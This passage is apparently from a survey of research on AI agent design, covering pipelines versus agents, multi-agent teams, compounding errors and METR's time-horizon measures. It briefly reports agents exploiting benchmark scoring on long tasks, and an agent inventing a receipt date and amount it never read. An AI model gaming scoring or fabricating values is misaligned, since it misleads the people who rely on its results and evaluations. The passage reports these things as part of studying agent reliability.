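Repairing broken code is harder to plan. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) created 130 test cases by introducing faults into the working code from five published studies. A repair counted only if the code ran and reproduced the original results.

The first approach was a fixed repair pipeline. Software ran the script, sent it and its error log to a model, ran the model's new version and repeated this up to five times. The fullest prompt also included the published article and the supporting scripts. The second approach used the same model, Qwen3-Coder, in two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, which could inspect the project, edit files and run code for up to 20 minutes.

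| Faults in the code | Fixed pipeline | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file paths, missing packages, typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Outdated packages, missing variables, combined faults | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing parts of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents' lead was largest on the simplest faults. A wrong file path is easy to correct once the model can list the files, but the pipeline gave it only the text in the prompt. The pipeline also had the model rewrite one script, while some of the hardest cases had faults in several files. Much of the benefit may have come from wider access to the project, as in the ServiceNow experiment, rather than from control over the order of steps. The time and retry limits also differed between the agents and the pipeline.

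The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice between a pipeline and an agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed pipeline repaired 73.5% of the hardest cases, more than the OpenCode agent did with Qwen3-Coder.

*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) varied a smaller part of the scaffold, the way it responds to a failure. The system writes scripts for engineering simulations, such as the bending of a beam under a load. The study ran 50 simple tasks three times under each of three recovery methods, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model.

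Without any recovery, 69% of runs finished. The next version applied four fixed rules to the script, such as using a coarser mesh if the mesh had failed, and ran it once more, which raised completion to 77%. In the last version, the model read the error log and rewrote the script, and 93% of runs finished.

Part of this gain may come from extra attempts, because the model could have three forced retries and the rules only one. A run also counted as "finished" if the simulation produced at least one image, so scores from two human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each result, are a better indication of quality. Out of 4 points, one rater gave the model's repairs an average of 3.59, the rules 3.17 and no recovery 2.74. The other rater's averages were 0.3 to 0.5 points lower, with the methods in the same order. The difference between the rules and no recovery was not statistically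 significant in the first rater's scores.

Even the model-led version was not fully open-ended, because code counted the retries and stopped the loop, and the model chose only how to repair the script. Lin and colleagues therefore show the value of letting a model choose the action at one point in a process, where the right action depends on an error message that can't be known in advance.

### Degrees of guidance

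A developer can also narrow a model's choices in a loop without fixing the steps. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) used two briefs for each of 12 office tasks, such as adding up a client's assets. The "high-autonomy" brief was short and vague, while the "low-autonomy" brief named the files to use and the format of the result. The agent used GPT-4o with the same scaffold and tools for both.

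With the detailed briefs, the agent passed 34 of 49 automatic checks, compared with 24 when the briefs were vague. It fully completed four tasks instead of two. It took slightly more steps, but the average cost fell from $0.137 to $0.124, apparently because it wasted fewer attempts on finding files. Nearly all the improvement came on calculation or analysis tasks. On tasks that required messaging colleagues or coordinating between several applications, the agent passed about 35% of the checks with either brief.

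Milsom uses "autonomy" to mean how much of the method is left to the model, not whether a person approves the agent's actions. The detailed briefs reduced this autonomy, but they also made the task easier by giving the model information it otherwise had to discover, such as the location of a file. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

More guidance doesn't always help. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, asked Claude Code to choose 10,000 training examples from 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. In each session, the agent could make ten selections and see how well a model trained on each one performed. The instructions became stricter while the training method and the tests stayed the same.

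| Guidance | Average score | Standard deviation | Selections that tried a new type of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 33.7 | 0.3 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Must cite evidence and state a hypothesis | 32.9 | 0.3 | 34% |
| Must adapt a published method | 34.0 | 0.8 | 67% |

For comparison, random selection scored 31.9. Optional guidance made the sessions more alike but barely changed the average. The agent mentioned more sophisticated strategies in its notes, then mostly went back to adjusting how many examples it took from each source. Of the two compulsory procedures, the requirement to cite evidence lowered the average, while the requirement to adapt a published method produced the best single result, 34.9, and the largest spread.

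This result shows that tighter rules don't always produce steadier results. A rule that forces an agent to try unfamiliar methods can make its results less predictable, which may be worthwhile in research but would be unsuitable for an airline. The samples are small, with three sessions for the version without guidance. Each compulsory procedure also combined several requirements, so Kang and colleagues don't claim to know which one made the difference.

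They propose that researchers report scaffold strength and measures of how the agent searched alongside every final score. Results from an open prompt and a strict protocol measure different things, even when the model and the task are the same. The Kumar study would have been more informative if it had tested a range of scaffold strengths, including a loop with a written procedure, which would fall between its default loop and its workflow.

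### Dividing the work among agents

A loop can also pass work to other loops. Sapkota and colleagues, among others, reserve the term "agentic AI" for such teams. If the airline has to move 40 passengers from one flight to another under a single rule, ten agents could take four passengers each and hardly need to communicate. But the steps depend on one another when a customer wants to split a fare between a travel certificate, a credit card and three gift cards, so a team would have to keep passing the remaining balance from agent to agent.

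*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that this difference between tasks matters more than the number of agents. The study tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work apart and software combines their results. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work. In a decentralised team, agents message one another directly. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages.

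The centralised team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. This is a relative change, so a score of 30% would become about 54%. The decentralised team gained 9.2% on web research. But on a planning game in which each move limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

Teams also tended to reduce accuracy on tasks that a single agent already completed more than 45% of the time. On WorkBench, one of the benchmarks, the best agents now complete nearly every task alone, so a second agent could add very little. The 45% figure is only a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations that the researchers held back for testing.

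The equal token budget makes the comparison fair but also affects the result. A team has to split the tokens that a single agent would have to itself, which may leave each member too few to handle complicated tools. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason for the teams' losses on tasks with many tools. A company that lets a team use more tokens might see smaller losses, but it would pay more.

### Extra agents or extra attempts

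Many studies have the opposite problem, because they let a team spend far more than the single agent it competes with. If five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, the team makes ten model calls. Comparing it with one call gives the discussion credit for the extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers would use the same number of tokens:

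```
k = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r
```

*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the share of a call's tokens that the answer takes up. With five agents, two rounds and answers that take up half of the tokens, *k* is 10 + 10 = 20, so a fair comparison for this debate is a majority vote among 20 separate answers.

Even a vote among five agents can be more accurate than a debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworks results from Choi and colleagues (2025) for 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among the same five agents before debating 74.7%.

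The same pattern appears across the nine studies in the audit. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline could also sample several answers. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget.

A simple model shows how discussion can make a team of agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round a wrong answer becomes right with probability *a* and a right answer becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start with the right answer, one round changes that share by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*. The share falls whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, the threshold is 75%. A team that starts at 80% gains 6 points from corrections and loses 8 from new mistakes.

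This could help explain why Kim and colleagues found losses where single agents already did well, although they studied a different kind of task. In the model, an agent is equally likely to change its answer whether one other agent disagrees or all of them do, which is unlikely in a real discussion.

There is also a theoretical case for a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an agent that reads everything should do at least as well as a team that passes summaries around, if both have the same budget for reasoning. In their tests on questions that combine several facts, single agents matched or beat teams. But the argument assumes that an agent uses its context perfectly, and accuracy falls as the context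 grows. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats this as a measurable trade-off. On an account-reconciliation task, it measured how a single agent's success changed as the task grew longer and how much a handoff to a new agent reduced success. From these two measurements it calculated the task length at which a chain of agents, each doing five steps, should begin to succeed more often than a single agent. The paper attributes much of the dispute to each side holding fixed the quantities that the other varies.

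Stronger models could make teams either more or less useful. Kim and colleagues report that the designs ranked much the same on newer models they hadn't used in their statistical fit. This result supports the ranking but not the size of the gains and losses.

Teams of small models can be a good alternative to one large model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams made up of one orchestrator and a few specialists that had little contact with one another. On tasks that required many tools, these teams could beat much larger single models that also had the tools. Extra reasoning by the orchestrator helped most, while extra reasoning by the specialists helped little or made results worse.

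### How errors spread through a team

If one agent misreads a booking and passes on the wrong date, the next agent may never look at the original record. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. They credit the centralised teams' orchestrator with catching mistakes before it combined the results. Members of the independent teams never communicated, so they couldn't pass errors to each other, but their errors still reached the final answer because nobody checked them.

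*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines failures in individual runs. Its taxonomy covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and divides the failures into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups these types fall into. Design failures include agents that ignore their assigned role and systems with no rule for when to stop. Coordination failures include agents that drift from the task or ignore what another agent has told them. Verification failures occur when the system doesn't check a result properly.

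Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. Their taxonomy covers only failures of teams, so it doesn't show whether teams fail more often than single agents. A single agent can also ignore its instructions or fail to stop.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting experiments. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's forecasts until the one with the correct minority view gave it up. A final check might have caught the first error but would probably have missed the second, because by then all the agents agreed.

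*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some of the failures Cemri and colleagues described, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur when each agent has its own private records. Instead, an agent may never discover that another agent can do a job, or may delegate work and then fail to use the result.

More capable models may not correct each other more often. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that fluent, persuasive explanations make other agents more likely to defer. This is a position paper, and its general claim that scale makes the problem worse needs wider testing. If the claim holds, the airline shouldn't count agreement among several copies of one model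 as independent confirmation.

### When fixing the steps helps

Fixing the steps helps when a developer can specify the right sequence in advance and intermediate results seldom change it. At the laboratory portal, every patient needed the same search, filters and download, so letting the agent choose its own steps mostly gave it more ways to miss a report. Fixed steps also help when a step must never be skipped. For example, System C can't change a booking before the customer accepts the offer, but System D can.

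A fixed sequence works poorly when the information that determines the next step appears only during the run. Nobody can list every way a researcher's code might be broken, and four repair rules covered too few of the errors in the engineering simulations. System C never finds the upgrade route for basic economy tickets for the same reason, although it at least fails the same way every time.

Developers can combine designs within one task. In the simulation study, code limited the number of retries while the model wrote the repairs. The agent at the laboratory portal navigated the pages itself, but ordinary code saved each report and checked for duplicates. The airline could let the model run the conversation and have the booking function reject any change without a recorded "yes" from the customer. That would protect the customer's consent and still allow the agent to find the upgrade route.

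Records of past runs can help the airline decide which parts to hard-code. If nearly all the successful runs for date changes follow the same sequence, the airline can write that sequence in code and run it at lower cost. If the runs differ because customers' tickets and requests differ, a system limited to one fixed sequence would refuse some requests that had previously succeeded.

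## Planning and error recovery on long tasks

A date change takes System D a handful of steps, while rebooking all 40 passengers from a cancelled flight may take hundreds. A longer run gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, and more of the later work can be affected by it. The agent also has more chances to notice and fix its mistakes, and much of the disagreement about long tasks is about how often agents do this.

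### Four abilities that people call planning

"Planning" can mean anything from picking a search term to running a project for a month. The table separates four abilities, using the rebooking job as an example.

| Ability | Rebooking 40 passengers | Narrow reading of "agentic" | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next call | After finding a booking, the agent searches for a seat | Required | Required |
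| Writing a plan before acting | It lists all 40 bookings and puts families first | Not required | Required |
| Revising the plan after feedback | The new flight fills up after 31 passengers, so it looks for a second one | Not required | Required |
| Holding a goal over hundreds of steps | It applies the same rule to passenger 40 as to passenger 1 | Not required | Required |

Some versions of the narrow reading also require a little planning, but a loop that only reacts to each result still meets most versions. The demanding reading is mainly about the last ability, though in practice it also requires the other three, because a plan for hundreds of steps will usually need changing.

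An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. A model might write a sensible plan for the 40 passengers and then stop after 25. Another might work through all 40 but keep trying to book them onto a flight that is already full. A benchmark that reports only whether the agent finished the task would give both the same failing score.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right independently with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

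| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If *p* is the accuracy per step, the task length at which success falls to 50% is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*), or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) base the argument of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* on this relationship. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks like diminishing returns on a test of single steps.

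The formula leaves out recovery. Let *e* be the error rate per step and *r* the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs before they do harm:

```
success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ
```

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (*e*) and corrects 90% of those errors (*r*), only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right the first time. An agent can therefore become dependable on long tasks by getting better at catching and correcting its errors, even if it makes them almost as often.

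The formula leaves out some drawbacks of checking. Repairs take extra steps, and an agent may "repair" something that was right. If it does this to one correct step in every thousand, the effective error rate doubles to about 0.2%, and success over 100 steps falls from 90% to 82%. Some errors, such as cancelling the wrong ticket, may also be impossible to undo.

The formula also gives only the chance of a perfect result. With a 99% chance of rebooking each passenger correctly, the agent gets all 40 right only 67% of the time, but on average it gets fewer than one booking wrong. That may be acceptable to an airline with staff who can fix one booking, but it would not be to a programmer whose software won't start because of one wrong line.

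### When the steps aren't independent

Errors tend to come in groups, so *p*ⁿ can underestimate the chance of a fully correct run. Suppose the agent's only likely mistake is to misread the rule for the cancelled flight, and it does so in 1% of runs. It will then rebook all 40 passengers correctly in 99% of runs, rather than the 67% that *p*ⁿ gives, but in the remaining 1% it will fail for all 40.

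Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If an agent's step accuracy is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, its average step accuracy is 99%. But its average success rate over 100 steps is 53%, well above the 37% that the formula gives for 99% accuracy on every task.

Independence can also fail in the other direction. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy changes during a run. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On each turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The prompt supplied all the necessary knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

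Larger models completed many more turns correctly than smaller ones, even where the smaller models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier conversation with versions that contained different numbers of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to get the next step wrong. Long context therefore explained only part of the decline, and the researchers call the rest self-conditioning.

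Training a model to reason before it answers largely removed self-conditioning, while using a bigger model did not. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Most agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less than it did for the models of early 2025. But adding numbers is much simpler than rebooking passengers, and a model that no longer self-conditions on sums may still be misled by its own wrong notes about a customer.

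Self-conditioning does not change *p*ⁿ, because under that formula the task has already failed at the first error. It matters for agents that can recover, because a repaired error stays in the context. If that error makes further errors more likely, *r* overstates the value of the repair. Starting again with a clean context could help, but the agent would lose whatever else it had learned, and keeping that information is a problem for memory.

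### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten clicks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced a measure based on human working time instead. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time.

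METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a falling curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate, which corresponds to this curve:

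```
success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
horizon at success rate p     = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
```

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In the compounding formula, this corresponds to a lower *e* and a higher *r*.

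By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those tasks take people instead of measuring it. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

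A new set of tasks followed in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it to test public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

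According to METR, a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people. It is often misread as how long an agent can run on its own, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code is usually faster, so a two-hour task in METR's suite may take a regular employee much less than two hours.

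A task must also be one connected piece of work. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, rebooking 40 passengers under a single rule is a short task, even though System D might need hundreds of calls. The time horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent will still apply the rule correctly at passenger 40.

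The exact time horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

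Cheating is another problem on the longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR found at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, for example because the agent had exploited the scoring. METR reviews suspicious runs and corrects their scores, but scores on other benchmarks with long tasks may not be corrected.

### Is the risk of failure constant?

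A company handing over real work usually wants a success rate well above 50%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate success on tasks of other lengths. He borrowed the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. Minutes here measure how long a person would need for the task.

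If the hazard rate is constant, success falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample. This is *p*ⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

```
success(t) = 2^(−t/h)
t          = h × log₂(1 / success)
```

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it, since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

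The model fitted the early data reasonably well, but later evidence counts against it. Metavert reports METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of one eighth rather than the predicted one third. These figures alone don't rule out one third, because METR's ranges run from 5 to 61 hours at 50% success and from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes at 80%.

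Hamilton (2026) made a stronger test, using the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

```
success(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)
```

With *k* = 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every AI model, generally around 0.6. This is stronger evidence than a better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepts the result and withdraws the constant-hazard hypothesis.

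The table applies the three values of *k* to tasks of different lengths. Hamilton's estimate for people is about 0.37.

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

When the hazard (the chance of failing at any given moment) falls over the course of a task, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first expected and worse on short ones. People's success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. If a person and an agent both had a 50% success rate at the same task length, the person would be the better choice for a task ten times as long, and the agent for one a tenth as long.

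METR records whether a run succeeded, and its curves compare different tasks of different lengths. Nobody has measured when in each run the agent went wrong, so the data don't show that an agent becomes less likely to go wrong the longer it has been working. A falling hazard could just mean that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If an agent can do some tasks easily and others hardly at all, it already fails most of the hard ones at short lengths, and its successes at longer lengths come mostly from the easy ones.

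METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks. GPT-5's success depended much more on what a task required than on its length.

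Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further departure from a constant hazard. In a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. The flat stretch also means that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

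Ord now thinks the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible to him before he looks at the data. Hamilton reasonably objects that the failure rate on METR's curve approaches zero as tasks get shorter, whereas real systems always make some random errors. However, the same is true of the Weibull curve.

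METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would spoil the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score 99% at any length. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in a similar way to the 50% and 80% horizons, and it may well be right. But an airline can't work out from that growth rate whether today's agent can do a two-minute booking change 99% of the time. The airline would have to test that directly, with many attempts at many different bookings.

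### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The tasks in METR's main suite are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that there is an enormous gap between METR-style estimates of time horizons and figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for the best models imply an 80% horizon of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI.

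The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the gap is less certain. Naam converted these models' scores on another index into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements. Some tasks that staff give an agent may also be impossible, an objection that Naam lists and responds to. A few impossible tasks have a large effect on an 80% time horizon. If a tenth of requests can't succeed, the agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

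OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A horizon of a few hours at about 50% success and 12 minutes at 80% would imply that success declines much more gradually with task length than under a constant hazard, which would put the 80% horizon at around an hour. This again looks like a mixture of tasks the agents can do and tasks they can't. The kind of work made a large difference, with success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models.

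### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

The rebooking job is hard only because it is long, and few benchmarks contain tasks like that. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) has 100 of them, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent might turn a folder of receipts into an expense report, mark a pile of exam papers or fill in an insurance claim from several bookings. Each task has a set-up stage, then a series of similar subtasks (such as entering one receipt), then closing actions (such as sending the finished form). A person needs roughly 50 to 200 steps to complete one task.

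The researchers scored each field, each subtask and each whole task.

| | Fields correct | Subtasks correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5 | 33.5% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| People | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4, the best agent, got half the subtasks right but finished only about 11% of tasks. If subtasks were independent, an agent with that accuracy would complete a task with five subtasks less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.4's correct subtasks seem to have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

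People finished a larger share of whole tasks than of subtasks. If a task counts only when every subtask is right, this shouldn't happen unless the averages give more weight to long tasks. The gap between people and agents is too large for this to explain, but its exact size is somewhat uncertain. The agents tested also predate GPT-6.

When the tasks are split at 100 steps, GPT-5.4's subtask accuracy fell modestly, from 54.9% on the shorter tasks to 47.9% on the longer ones, but its success on whole tasks fell by more than half, from 16.2% to 6.8%. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, although the longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

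Wu and colleagues found that agents failed at both planning and execution. Agents picked the next receipt haphazardly instead of going through the folder in order, so they could easily miss some. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered two of the five supporting files, moved on to the email and didn't send it. In an expense report, Agent S2.5 clicked the upload button before opening any receipt. It then invented a date and an amount because it had never read the real ones.

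To stop agents from quitting early, the researchers added an orchestrator, which listed the subtasks and gave each one to a new agent in turn, but subtask accuracy fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one run, the fifth agent deleted receipts that earlier agents had uploaded, searched for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth agent found a half-finished form, had no information about what had happened and misunderstood its task. The orchestrator kept track of the subtasks but didn't make any of them easier, and the new agents couldn't recover from errors they hadn't been told about.

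A human demonstration helped much more, raising subtask accuracy from 25.3% to 41.2%. The researchers recorded a person doing a few subtasks, broke the recording into steps and showed the agent the relevant steps as it worked. The agent apparently needed a procedure for handling each receipt more than it needed an overall plan. With both the orchestrator and the demonstration, accuracy was only 27.4%.

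How easily an agent can undo its mistakes probably matters too. GPT-5.4 got 66.5% of subtasks right in web forms, 29.0% in spreadsheets and 24.0% in documents. Wu and colleagues point out that a web form limits the damage from a wrong click, while one misplaced paste can ruin a spreadsheet. The subtasks also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reversibility alone.

### Autonomy as a limit on complexity

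An airline deciding how much of the rebooking to hand over might want a single number for how complicated a job the agent can manage. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, propose one:

```
autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H
```

*SR(k)* is the success rate on tasks of complexity *k*, and *H* is the lowest success rate the user will accept. Complexity is the number of distinct steps in a task after software merges low-level actions, such as clicks, into meaningful units. "Autonomy" here means an agent's ability to work without help rather than its permission to act without approval.

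Wang and colleagues prefer this measure to human working time because a task may take a person a long time for reasons that don't make it harder for an agent. They applied it to recorded runs from the 43 benchmarks in their study. Success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software engineering, where agents did best and developers have concentrated their efforts. Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had few or no tasks with more than six steps, so there is little evidence about longer tasks there.

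An advantage of the definition is that the user must choose *H*. The same agent may have a high level of autonomy at a 50% threshold and a very low one at 95%.

Its measure of complexity is less convincing. It uses the steps agents took, so an agent that takes unnecessary steps on a simple task could make the task look complex. Such agents also fail more often, so this would exaggerate the link between complexity and failure. When the researchers had a language model compare tasks from neighbouring levels, it agreed with the ranking 82.6% of the time. Taking the largest *k* can also hide failures on simpler work. Agents struggled with simple tasks that involved finding information or dealing with other people, but an agent that failed at level 2 and passed at level 5 would receive a score of 5.

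Wang and colleagues recommend splitting a task that is above the agent's limit into simpler parts. But by the compounding formula, if each of five parts succeeds 80% of the time and nobody checks them, all five succeed only 33% of the time. Splitting helps when a person or program can check each part before the next one starts. The orchestrator in *OS-Marathon* moved on whenever an agent reported that it had finished, which is a much weaker test.

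### Half a million lines of code

Large software projects from 2026 are the best evidence against the view that long autonomous work is inherently unreliable. People can reach that view from the compounding argument, by reasoning that any error rate above zero will ruin a long enough task.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

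If Claude had written 99.99% of the lines in a program that size correctly the first time, more than 50 would still have been wrong. A project like this depends on finding and repairing errors, which makes *r* far more important than *p*.

Porting a program makes errors unusually easy to find. The old version already defines how the new one should behave. Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of mistake before the program runs. Bun's tests are largely in TypeScript, so the same tests can run against both versions. A bad edit is also easy to reverse, unlike a cancelled ticket.

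The case refutes the strongest version of the claim, but it doesn't show that an agent can be left alone for 11 days, because an engineer supervised the work and could step in. Much of a port also divides into separate files, so by METR's rule it may be closer to many medium-sized tasks than to one enormous one. Tests catch only the errors they cover, and rerunning them won't catch the rest. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025. Companies also rarely write about rewrites they abandon.

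Agents do worse where nobody can write such tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

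Training is part of the reason. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check for success. Models therefore get the most practice on the kinds of tasks where they can later check their own work. This makes it hard to tell how much of their success on long coding tasks comes from the checks and how much from the practice. An experiment could run the same agent on a long coding task with and without access to the tests, and compare the results.

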